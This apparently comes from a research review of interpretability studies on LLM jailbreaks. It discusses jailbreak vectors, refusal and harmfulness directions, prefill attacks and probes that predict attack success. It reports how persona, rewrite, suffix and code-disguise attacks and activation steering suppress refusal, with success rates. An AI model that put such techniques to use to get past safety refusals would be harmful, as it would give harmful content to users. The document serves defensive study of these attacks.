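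The addition experiment shows that the model can produce a harmful answer without any jailbreak text in the prompt. However, adding a vector can have a very different success rate from using the attack it came from. On Qwen, the attack that hides the request among poetry tasks succeeded 30% of the time, while adding its vector succeeded 84% of the time. On Vicuna 13B, the AIM persona succeeded 97% of the time and its vector only 50%. The vector could be stronger or weaker than the text because it affects every token position, its length no longer matches the attack's own shift, and it contains only the average change.

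These ASRs are also less certain than those for subtraction, because Ball and colleagues used two automated judges and took the higher of their scores, which would tend to count too many answers as harmful. This overcounting can't explain the gap between jailbreak vectors and random ones, since the same judges scored the answers for both.

A similar experiment has since succeeded in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) steers LLaVA 1.5 7B on harmful inputs that it had refused. Steering with a jailbreak direction produced an ASR between 67.7% and 80.1%, compared with 0.9% to 1.6% for a random direction. The paper also tests transfer between kinds of harm, which Ball and colleagues did not separate. A direction computed from one category, such as privacy violations, helped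 block jailbreaks in four others.

### Random vectors and damaged answers

The random vector stopped some jailbreaks only by spoiling the answer, and its effect varied between attacks. On Vicuna 13B, it had no effect on two types of jailbreak and reduced the ASR to 0% on another, where the model produced only a line break. Most of the jailbreak vectors led to direct refusals, so the ASRs probably understate the difference between the two kinds of vector.

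One random vector is still a limited control, because different random vectors might have different effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models plan stories, steered the open model OLMo with a random direction perpendicular to the one of interest. This shifted the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the six strengths tested. Ball and colleagues' main differences are much larger, so the choice of random vector is unlikely to explain them.

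A bigger limitation is that a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any given direction. In 5,000 dimensions, its typical cosine with the refusal direction is about 1/√5000, or 0.014. The control can therefore show that a disturbance of this size isn't enough by itself, but not that the vector has to come from jailbreaks, because any meaningful vector that overlaps with refusal might work too. Steering with the happiness vector could have tested this, but Ball and colleagues report only its cosines.

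Subtracting the jailbreak vectors also made the models' ordinary answers worse. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna models and MPT, by up to 5 in the Llama models and by 16 in Qwen. Some refusals also became repetitive. Vicuna 13B, for example, kept restating that various activities were illegal. Qwen, which lost the most accuracy, was also the model in which subtraction stopped nearly every jailbreak, so part of that success may have come from steering too strongly. Ball and colleagues expect that adjusting the strength and layer of the steering would reduce the damage.

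They don't report testing whether the steered models refused harmless requests, so it is unclear whether subtracting the vector undoes the jailbreak or makes the model refuse almost everything.

### What transfer between attacks requires

Ball and colleagues infer from the transfer between types that different jailbreaks share an underlying mechanism, though in some places they more cautiously call it a shared component. A three-dimensional example shows why the difference matters.

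In a three-dimensional example, the first axis represents the strength of refusal, and the other two represent anything else an attack changes, such as the persona or the format of the answer. Attack A shifts the activation by (−3, 3, 0) and attack B by (−3, 0, 3). Each vector has length √18 and their dot product is 9, so their cosine is 9/18 = 0.5, which is within the range Ball and colleagues found.

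A plain harmful request starts at (5, 0, 0), and the model refuses it. Attack B moves it to (2, 0, 3). Refusal has fallen from 5 to 2, and the model answers. Now subtract A's vector:

(2, 0, 3) − (−3, 3, 0) = (5, −3, 3)

Refusal is back to 5, so the model refuses again, even though A and B have nothing in common on the other two axes. The activation is still 4.24 away from that of the plain request, the same distance that attack B had moved it.

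This isn't peculiar to the chosen numbers. If two vectors have the same length L, the distance that remains after subtracting one from the other is

L × √(2 − 2 cos)

For cosines between 0.49 and 0.66, the remaining distance is between 101% and 82% of L. If the vectors have equal lengths, subtracting the vector of a different attack at the average similarities that Ball and colleagues report would therefore bring the activation little or no closer to where it was before the jailbreak. The near-zero ASRs would have to come from undoing the part of the shift that matters for refusal.

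The same reasoning applies to addition. Adding A to the plain request gives (2, 3, 0), so refusal is again 2. Adding (−3, 0, 0) would have the same effect on refusal, and so would adding a vector with −3 on the first axis and something unrelated to jailbreaks on the others. A random vector of the same length in 5,000 dimensions would typically change refusal by only 0.06.

The missing test matters because subtracting A might also make the model refuse harmless requests. Subtracting A from a harmless request at (0, 0, 0) gives (3, −3, 0), so its refusal strength is now 3, higher than that of the jailbroken request before steering. Whether the model then refuses depends on how much refusal strength triggers a refusal.

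Transfer between attacks therefore requires only that both reduce refusal, which they could do by entirely different means. A suffix might draw attention away from the harmful words, as Arditi and colleagues found, while a persona might make harmful answers seem appropriate to a character. Both would lower the activation along the first axis, and steering along that axis would counter both. This may be enough for a defence, but it leaves the rest of each attack's effect unexplained.

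Experiments with other vectors support this reading. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits not explicitly tied to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and a tendency to make things up. They obtained each vector by contrasting two answers to the same multiple-choice questions, one that displayed the trait and one that did not. They then steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

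Steering towards some traits raised the ASR by as much as 57 percentage points, and steering towards others lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak template, changes were usually below 15 points, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5 14B, where steering towards self-awareness raised the ASR from 4% to 42%. A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect. For example, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models harder to jailbreak.

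Cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted a vector's effect on the ASR much better. Li and colleagues used a template that dictates how the answer should begin, and measured how quickly each vector raised or lowered the ASR as they increased its strength. In five of the six models, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in this rate between vectors. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, it explained only 2%. When they removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vector's effect on the ASR shrank, which is evidence that this part causes much of the effect.

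*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from entirely harmless data can also make jailbreaks more successful. Steering Llama and Gemma models to be more compliant, or to answer in a structured data format, weakened refusal. In some cases, attacks that adapted to the model reached an ASR of 99%.

Ball and colleagues conclude from the addition experiment that they can extract what makes jailbreaks work. Given these results, it's safer to conclude that their vectors contain enough of something that suppresses refusal. Jailbreak vectors may contain more of it than sycophancy or formatting vectors, but the strengths in these studies aren't directly comparable.

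A single refusal axis may also be too simple to explain some attacks, such as PAIR. Chua and colleagues found that the refusal direction stayed active during PAIR attacks. Ball and colleagues did not test PAIR, so their results don't show whether subtracting a persona's vector would stop it.

### Removing harmfulness from the vectors

Ball and colleagues tested what the vectors share. They computed a harmfulness vector h by contrasting harmful questions with harmless ones, and found that successful jailbreaks lowered the activations' similarity to h in most models. They then removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lies along h, leaving a residual vector. If the removed part accounts for the transfer, the residual vectors should no longer stop jailbreaks of other types. In the three-dimensional example, removing the first axis leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). These have a cosine of 0,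 and subtracting either one doesn't change refusal.

Despite its name, the "harmfulness vector" probably mixes harmfulness with refusal, so the experiment can't separate the two. Ball and colleagues measured it at the closing tag, where other researchers extract the refusal direction, and adding the vector made models refuse harmless questions.

The table shows the average ASR after subtracting each kind of vector from successful jailbreaks.

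| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Residual vectors | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 18.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

The paper's summary gives 35.4% for the residual vectors for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The results for the individual vectors for Llama 3 8B average 18.8%, so its summary figure is probably a copying error.

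In every model except MPT, the vectors became much less effective. This is stronger evidence than the transfer alone, because it identifies a part of the vectors that accounts for much of their effect. But the residual vectors still stopped more jailbreaks than the random vector, and their similarity to each other fell only slightly. The attacks must therefore have more in common than the direction h, unlike those in the three-dimensional example.

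The remaining similarity could come from aspects of harmfulness or refusal that h fails to capture. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that one contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may miss part of a property that spans several dimensions, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal. The similarity could also come partly from the extra text that nearly all jailbreaks contain, although this alone wouldn't explain why the residual vectors still stop jailbreaks.

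In MPT, h may be a poor direction. Its jailbreak vectors did not clearly oppose h, whereas those in the other models did. In the one example the paper prints, adding h to a harmless question made MPT hedge but still answer. If h is a poor direction there, removing it should change little.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue against explaining all jailbreaks in the same way, because different attacks may change different concepts inside the model, and the same attack may work for one kind of harmful request but not for another. For each successful jailbreak, their method looks for a small set of changes that restores the refusal. At each step, it resets one sparse feature at one token to its level in the plain request, then recalculates which change would help most.

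In a Llama chat model, this took six changes on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. So a model can refuse again while most of the jailbreak's effect on its activations remains, as in the three-dimensional example. The average doesn't show whether different attacks need the same changes. If they did, that would be better evidence for a shared mechanism than transfer between average vectors.

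### Pushing failed jailbreaks towards success

Ball and colleagues compare prompts that contain a jailbreak with prompts that don't. *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security* (Chia and Pan, 2025) instead compares successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Both groups contain jailbreak text, so the extra text is much less likely to account for the difference in activations.

One study took jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, attached questions about cyberattacks and ran them on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe or jailbroken. The researchers reduced the activations at layer 9 to three dimensions chosen to separate the two groups, computed the difference between the group averages, and converted it back into a full-length vector. Adding this vector to the activations of a failed jailbreak should push the model towards the state of a successful one.

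After two trial runs, Chia and Pan kept only the 99 prompts for which the push had produced a jailbreak both times. They ran each one five more times with the push and ten times without it. The push led to significantly more jailbreaks for nine of the 99 prompts, which they describe as a success rate of about 9%.

The 99 prompts were already the most promising ones, so the push would probably turn a smaller share of all failed jailbreaks into successes. On the other hand, five runs can reveal only large effects. A prompt that never produced a jailbreak in the ten ordinary runs needed at least three in the five pushed runs to pass the significance test. Two would give a p-value of 0.095, above the threshold of 0.05, and the prompt would count as unchanged.

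In 99 tests at the 5% level, up to about five prompts could also pass by chance, and Chia and Pan describe no correction for this. As a control, they shuffled the entries of the vector and tried it on the nine prompts that had changed, and none changed significantly. But this test was stricter than the one used for the original vector. It compared five runs with five, so a prompt that never succeeded without the push needed four successes to pass instead of three.

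Chia and Pan suggest that safe and jailbroken behaviour may be *attractors*, a term from neuroscience for states that a network settles into and tends to stay in. Their evidence is that the push still had a distinct effect on activations after layer 9, whereas the shuffled vector had little. This evidence is weak because a vector added to the residual stream at one layer remains in later ones unless something cancels it. A better test would be whether activations return to the same state after small pushes in different directions.

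The experiment suggests that one direction can turn some failed jailbreaks into successful ones, but the effect is far less reliable than the one Ball and colleagues found. The weaker result could be due to differences in model, layer and type of vector, or to GPT-4o's labelling of borderline answers, which Chia and Pan note was inconsistent. Jailbreaks may also fail for different reasons, in which case the average difference between successful and failed ones would fit few individual prompts. That would also help explain why probes trained on some attacks often fail on held-out ones.

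## Measurements of harm recognition and refusal, from prompt to answer

When a jailbreak succeeds, the model's activations may no longer mark the request as harmful, or the model may answer even though they do. Early results on which of these happens seemed to conflict. Ball and colleagues describe an experiment from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) in which a model's activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests under two jailbreaks. In Ball and colleagues' own experiments, most of the effective jailbreaks weakened the signal of harmfulness in the activations.

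Both findings can be true because Zou and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of request could still be told apart, while Ball and colleagues measured how far a jailbreak moved the activations. A jailbreak can lower the projection a long way without changing a probe's label, as in the background section's two-dimensional example.

The size of the drop also poorly predicts whether an attack works. On Qwen1.5 14B Chat, an evil-confidant persona had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% but barely lowered harmfulness. In MPT 7B, the drop was weaker than in the other models. If jailbreaks succeeded by reducing harm recognition, the most successful attacks should produce the largest drops. In the published version, Ball and colleagues still propose harmfulness suppression as a potential common mechanism.

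Ball and colleagues took their measurements at the tag that closes the user's message. Later work suggests that this position matters a great deal.

### Two token positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which is part of the chat template. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

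Removing the template tokens that follow the request lowered the share of harmful requests refused from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models may form part of their refusal while processing these tokens. But they still refused most of the requests without them, and an unfamiliar format could weaken refusal for other reasons.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so an average over each group mixes harmfulness with refusal. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues looked at the exceptions. They collected harmful requests that a model answered without any jailbreak, and harmless ones that it refused, such as questions that merely sound dangerous. For each activation x, they computed

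s = cos(x, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(x, mean of answered harmless requests)

A positive score means the activation is closer to the average for refused harmful requests. If a position mainly reflects harmfulness, harmful requests that the model answered should score above zero there. If it mainly reflects refusal, those requests should score below zero, and harmless requests that the model refused should score above zero.

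In all three models, the average scores followed harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last token of the prompt. The refusal pattern appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

This suggests that a jailbroken prompt's activations near the end of the template may resemble those of harmless prompts only because the model is about to answer both. The drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured could therefore be partly a drop in refusal.

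The evil confidant attack doesn't fit this reading well. It succeeds 97% of the time, so it should greatly reduce any refusal signal, but the measurement barely changed. In Qwen's chat format, several template tokens follow the closing tag, so the activations at that tag may not yet determine whether the model refuses or answers.

### Testing whether the two directions have different effects

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

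They then added each direction to the activations while the models read harmless requests. The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, at layer 9, and the refusal direction up to 100%, at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

Refusal rates can't show whether the directions do different things, because a model may refuse either because a request seems harmful or because something pushes it directly towards refusing. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which these two causes lead to opposite replies. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. If the request is harmless, making it seem harmful should change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while a push towards refusing should keep it at "No", since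 that word is typical of refusals.

The main results come from Qwen2, and Zhao and colleagues report similar ones for the other models.

| Request | Change to the activations | Reply without steering | Reply with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | No | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction subtracted | No | Tends towards "Certainly" |
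| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Certainly | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Certainly | Stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changed the reply as we would expect if it represents harmfulness. It can't simply be a weaker refusal direction, because adding it made the model less likely to answer with the refusal word.

The refusal direction seems to act on the wording of the reply. Subtracting it from a harmless request made the model more likely to reply that the request could cause harm. A general shift from "No" towards agreement explains this result better than an increase in perceived danger, which would be a strange effect of removing refusal.

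That push also weakens the last comparison in the table. Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmful request pushes the model towards "Certainly", which was already its reply. If the subtraction also made the request seem slightly less harmful, the push could hide that change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction has no influence on how harmful a request seems.

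### Which jailbreaks leave harmfulness in place

Zhao and colleagues next measured three kinds of jailbreak: GCG suffixes, persuasive rewriting, and templates into which an attacker inserts the request. At each position, they averaged the score s over all layers. Suffixes and templates generally lowered the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasive rewriting sometimes lowered the harmfulness score below zero too.

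They also used the harmfulness score as a detector, labelling a prompt harmful if its score was above zero. The detector's accuracy on successful attacks is the share of those attacks that still scored above zero.

| Harmful prompts that the model answered | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a GCG suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| With a jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
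| With persuasive rewriting | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Without a jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

The suffix results are consistent with the idea that a model can represent a prompt as harmful and still answer it. Llama 2 represented more than half of the successful persuasion prompts as harmless, compared with a quarter for Qwen2. Both Llama models still represented template prompts as harmful, but Qwen2 did so only about half the time.

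On average, the harmful requests that the models answered scored as harmful at the last instruction token. But in Llama 3 and Qwen2, over 40% of these requests scored as harmless (last row). Some of them may be borderline, and the models may have answered others because they did not detect the harm.

A score above zero is also a lenient standard. A jailbreak could greatly reduce a prompt's measured harmfulness and still leave it closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one, so Zou and colleagues and Ball and colleagues could both be right. A template that repeatedly mentions breaking rules might also score above zero whatever request it contains. The score can show that the model recognizes harm in the request itself only if a harmless request in the same template scores below zero.

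Fine-tuning can also make a model comply. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal representation. If a model can start complying while both scores stay much the same, the scores leave out something that determines whether it refuses.

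The harmfulness direction may be a rough average over different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across categories of risk than refusal directions did. An attack might therefore hide one kind of harm better than another, and measurements along a single direction could miss the difference.

### A persona, a rewrite and a code disguise

Chua and colleagues used the same approach on Llama 3.1 8B for the three attacks described earlier (DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack), each from a different family. They also measured the signals in the answer.

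The harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and much less alike between layers 20 and 28. When the two directions nearly coincide, an attack can hardly reduce activation along one without also reducing it along the other, so Chua and colleagues took their main measurements at layer 27.

| Attack | Harmfulness at the end of the request | Refusal just before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
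|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Suppressed | High |
| PAIR | Below the level of harmless prompts | Active | High |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Moderate |

The PAIR result agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for persuasion, although the studies used different rewriting attacks and models. But it is hard to explain why the PAIR prompts succeeded while the refusal signal was active, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations near the end of the prompt show whether the model will refuse. The signal may have been strong enough to measure but too weak to cause a refusal, or refusal may also depend on the harmfulness signal that PAIR suppresses.

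Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational questions, which the model represents as even less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. But part of the drop in PAIR's harmfulness score may have a simpler explanation. It may reflect the wording of the request or the way it ends, rather than the model's assessment of its content. The score was negative in nearly every layer, and the effect was strongest in two places, one of which was the first few layers, where the model has done very little processing.

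To measure harm recognition and refusal during the answer, Chua and colleagues built two more directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of a response. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones. The refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers obtained by ablating the original refusal direction.

During DAN and PAIR answers, the harm-recognition and refusal signals both rose to about the level seen with plain harmful requests. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the prompt, but that the refusal signal comes too late to change the answer. The claim about timing is their interpretation, since they did not move the signal earlier to see whether the same jailbreaks would fail.

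The harmfulness signal may also return only because the model is writing harmful text, since a direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones should respond to such text. Its return would then show that the model's activations represent what it is writing, but not that the model has reconsidered the request.

The high refusal signal is more surprising, since harmful answers should score lower than refusals on a direction that contrasts the two. The signal may be high partly because Chua and colleagues measured each group of prompts at the token where its signal peaked, and a peak can be high even if most of the answer scores low.

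In Qwen 2.5 7B, DAN and PAIR prompts both kept moderate to high levels of harmfulness and refusal at layer 24, so neither attack removed one signal and preserved the other as cleanly as in Llama. CodeAttack prompts again looked harmless. During the answer, the two signals were much harder to tell apart in Qwen, where the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

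Chua and colleagues also computed the directions in Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. In all five models, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the answer were broadly similar, and so were the two refusal directions. This supports using the directions in other models, but the attack measurements come only from Llama and Qwen. They also cover only three attacks, one per family, which is too few to tell whether all personas suppress refusal or whether all rewrites suppress harmfulness.

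### When the attacker writes the start of the answer

A prefill attack leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, which makes timing easier to study. Kwon used prefill attacks to look for the point at which a model that would have refused starts to comply.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a probe at the last token of the prompt in Qwen2.5 1.5B gave harmful requests an average score of 0.975 when the model complied under attack and 0.966 when it refused. Harmless requests averaged 0.055. The attack left these scores unchanged by design, but they were already high for harmful requests, so a failure to recognize the harm does not explain why the model complied.

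Kwon then tried to restore the refusals by adding the probe's harm direction to the activations at the opening words and throughout the answer. With the attack in place, the model refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 14% on average for random vectors of the same length. But the random vectors' effects varied widely, and with at least one of them the model refused 60%. On new prompts, the figures were 42% for the harm direction and 13% for random vectors.

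Steering the opening and the first few tokens after it restored 42% of refusals, about as many as steering the whole answer did. Steering the second half of the answer restored only 6%, even at double strength. This fits Chua and colleagues' idea that a signal can arrive too late.

But the important positions seem to be the opening words that the attacker supplies. When Kwon steered only the tokens the model generated, at most 3% of refusals returned. DAN and PAIR don't supply those opening words, so the result may not apply to them.

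A more complex change to the activations worked better than a change along one direction. Kwon averaged the activations early in ordinary refusals, subtracted the corresponding average for attacked answers, and added the difference to the activations during new attacks. This restored 74% of refusals, compared with 0% for a random vector, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. A similar experiment on Phi-3-mini restored 69%.

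Kwon also tested whether the model keeps complying because later tokens draw on the opening words. Blocking the early part of the answer from attending to those words raised refusals from 3% to 24%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

The same intervention reduced the rate of harmful answers from 64% to 25% in a version of the model without safety training, while the control left it at 64%. This suggests that prefill attacks rely largely on a language model's general tendency to continue the text it is given. Kwon found only a small additional effect specific to safety training. The result supports part of Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives, in which a refusal is unlikely to follow an agreeable opening.

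### How well one direction captures refusal

Nearly every harmful request succeeded under the full attack, which left too few refusals for comparison. Kwon therefore used a weaker opening on 70 harmful requests, of which the model refused 41 and answered 29. All 70 were harmful and had the same opening, so a difference between the refused and answered requests should reveal more about refusal itself.

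Kwon used the *area under the curve* (AUC) to measure how well activations separated refused requests from answered ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. For example, if two refused requests score 5 and 2, and two answered ones score 3 and 1, the refused request scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance would give 0.5.

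Kwon's two groups, of 41 and 29 requests, form 1,189 pairs with one request from each group. The best single direction, at layer 27, ordered about 864 of these pairs correctly, which gives the 0.73 reported earlier. The full probe ordered about 1,008 correctly, which gives 0.85. Both figures are probably too high because each is the best of many layers, and the single direction is also the best of several token positions. The difference between them is also uncertain because there were only 70 requests. Kwon's 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.33.

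At layer 12, the refusal direction had an AUC of 0.648, barely above the harm direction's 0.640. Steering with the refusal direction during the full attack restored at most 7% of refusals at layer 12 and none at layer 27. The 7% figure comes from Kwon's appendix, while the main text reports 0% throughout.

This makes it harder to describe a prompt by two numbers, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Among harmful requests, Kwon's refusal direction leaves much of the difference between refusing and answering unexplained and gives almost no control over the outcome. The full probe also did better than the best single direction in three other sizes of Qwen, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

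The conflict with earlier results is smaller than it looks, because the studies use the same names for different measurements.

| Study | Where "harmfulness" comes from | Where "refusal" comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Tag that closes the user's message | No separate measurement |
| Zhao and colleagues | Last instruction token | Last token of the prompt |
| Chua and colleagues | Last instruction token, then the answer | Post-instruction token, then the answer |
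| Kwon | Last token of the prompt | Start of the answer, after a weaker opening |

Kwon computed the harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts, at the position where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal. It closely resembles what Arditi and colleagues called the refusal direction, so the 48% of refusals it restored may be another case of ordinary refusal steering. Kwon computed a separate refusal direction from 41 refused and 29 answered requests, all of them harmful. This direction differs from Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so its failure doesn't contradict the success of theirs.

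Some evidence suggests that Kwon's probe does track harm. The model refused 59% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, but the probe gave these questions an average score of only 0.225. Even if every question the model answered had scored zero, the refused ones would have averaged only about 0.38, compared with 0.98 for harmful requests. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that refused harmless questions resemble refused harmful ones at the same position, the last token of the prompt. That token probably carries information about both harmfulness and refusal, and the result depends on which prompts a study compares and how it reads the activations.

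Low cosine similarity between a harm direction and a refusal direction is also not enough to show that they represent separate features. Kwon first took a similarity of about 0.1 as a sign that refusal relies on a separate feature, but later withdrew the claim because refusals of harmless but alarming questions had inflated the difference. Zhao and colleagues' claim that the features are separate is better supported because they also ran a steering experiment, in which the two directions had opposite effects.

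### Refusal while a model reasons

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps between the request and the answer, where an ordinary chat model has only a few template tokens. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a linear probe to track refusal across these steps. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's refusal score stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

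These models registered the request as harmful, and their activations pointed towards refusal for most of the reasoning, so a measurement taken halfway through would have made them look safe. Similarly, with DAN in Llama, the request still registers as harmful but refusal is low just before the answer. The timing differs from Chua and colleagues' account of the answer itself, because here the refusal signal comes early and then disappears.

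A probe's score may drop suddenly near the end of the reasoning simply because the tokens there are of a different kind from those before them. Kwon found a similar problem at the start of answers, where harmless opening words lowered the projection onto the harm direction even more than the attack did. This explanation is less likely for the reasoning models, because ablating about 3% of attention heads, selected for working against refusal, reduced the ASR to below 10%. The loss of refusal near the end of the reasoning therefore seems to depend at least partly on components that affect the model's behavior.

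## Predicting from activations whether a jailbreak will succeed

The activations at the end of a prompt partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a probe might predict whether a jailbreak will succeed before the model starts responding. Probes also offer another way to compare attacks, because a probe trained on some attacks should work on others if they succeed for the same reason.

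Kirch and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 300 harmful requests, both plainly and with each of 35 attack methods, for a total of 10,800 prompts. The attacks ranged from personas and ciphers to GCG suffixes and prompts that begin with a series of invented dialogues. An automated judge labelled each answer as harmful or not. Most attempts failed, with an overall ASR between 4.8% and 12.4% in four of the models and 35.9% in Ministral 8B, which has no explicit safety training.

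### Known attacks and held-out attacks

The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. The researchers compared linear probes with two non-linear kinds, a small transformer and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) with one hidden layer of eight units. They balanced the data so that half the prompts were successful jailbreaks.

The main test used a held-out fifth of the prompts, so the probes had been trained on every type of attack but not on those prompts. The transfer test used the ten most successful attacks. Probes were trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and this was repeated for each attack. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on balanced data.

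| Model | Linear, known attacks | MLP, known attacks | Linear, held-out attacks (mean) | MLP, held-out attacks (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 75% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 86% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 81% | 64% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 87% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 81% | 41% | 51% |

The transformer probes were 70% to 88% accurate on known attacks. On held-out attacks, mean accuracy was under 70% for every kind of probe in every model except Ministral, and accuracy on individual attacks often fell below 50%.

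The probes' high accuracy on known attacks may come partly from recognizing the type of attack. Suppose persona attacks succeed 90% of the time and cipher attacks 10%. A probe that could only tell the two apart would be right 90% of the time on an equal mix, by predicting that every persona succeeds and every cipher fails. Telling attacks apart should be easy, because in a 2024 workshop version of the study, Kirch and colleagues found that activations cluster by attack method. They compare their probes with random guessing, but not with a classifier that uses only the type of attack.

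The accuracies on held-out attacks are also hard to interpret, because they depend on how often each attack succeeds. Each test appears to use all 300 prompts for an attack, and most of these failed in the safer models. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the best attack succeeded only 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time, far more often than any of the probes. On Ministral, some attacks succeed over 90% of the time, so a probe could do well by nearly always predicting success. The better transfer of Ministral's probes may therefore not come from a shared mechanism.

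A probe with low accuracy may still score successful prompts higher than failed ones. Suppose the wording of a new attack raises the scores of all 300 prompts above the probe's threshold. The probe then labels them all as successful, and if only 42 succeed, its accuracy is 14%. But if those 42 have the highest scores, the AUC is 1.

The workshop version covers only Gemma 7B, but it avoids the problem of unequal groups by testing each held-out attack on equal numbers of successes and failures. The linear probe's accuracy still fell from 93% on known attacks to an average of 64% on held-out ones, and the MLP's fell from 87% to 59%, so the unbalanced tests are not the only reason for the poor transfer. The two versions also differ in other ways. For example, the most effective attack on Gemma had an ASR of 83% in the workshop version, while none exceeded 35% in the published version.

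The tests may even overstate how well probes transfer to new kinds of attack. For example, the collection contains several personas, so a probe tested on one persona may have been trained on others.

### Steering with the probes

Kirch and colleagues then used the probes to change the models' behaviour. With a linear probe, they steered along its weight vector w. With a non-linear probe, they set a target for the probe's score and moved the activation towards it in small steps:

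x becomes x − η × (gradient of L with respect to x)

L is the squared difference between the probe's score and the target, and η is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which L rises fastest, so moving against it brings the score closer to the target.

They applied these changes at every token in the middle layer and tested the models on 100 plain harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered.

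| Model | No steering | Linear, towards success | MLP, towards success | Linear, towards failure | MLP, towards failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 21% | 34% | 53% | 13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 17% | 39% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 20% | 39% | 13% | 2% |
| Ministral 8B | 45% | 54% | 54% | 25% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 14% | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| Mean | 21.0% | 27.8% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 4.8% |

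On average, the MLP probes had a larger effect in both directions. They nearly doubled the share of requests that the models answered, though the strongest text jailbreaks raised it further, to 49.4%. Steering towards failure with the MLP probes also reduced the share more than briefly fine-tuning the models on the probes' training data, which lowered it to 11.8%. The effects varied widely between models. Qwen barely responded to either method, and on Ministral the linear probe was as effective as the MLP at increasing harmful answers.

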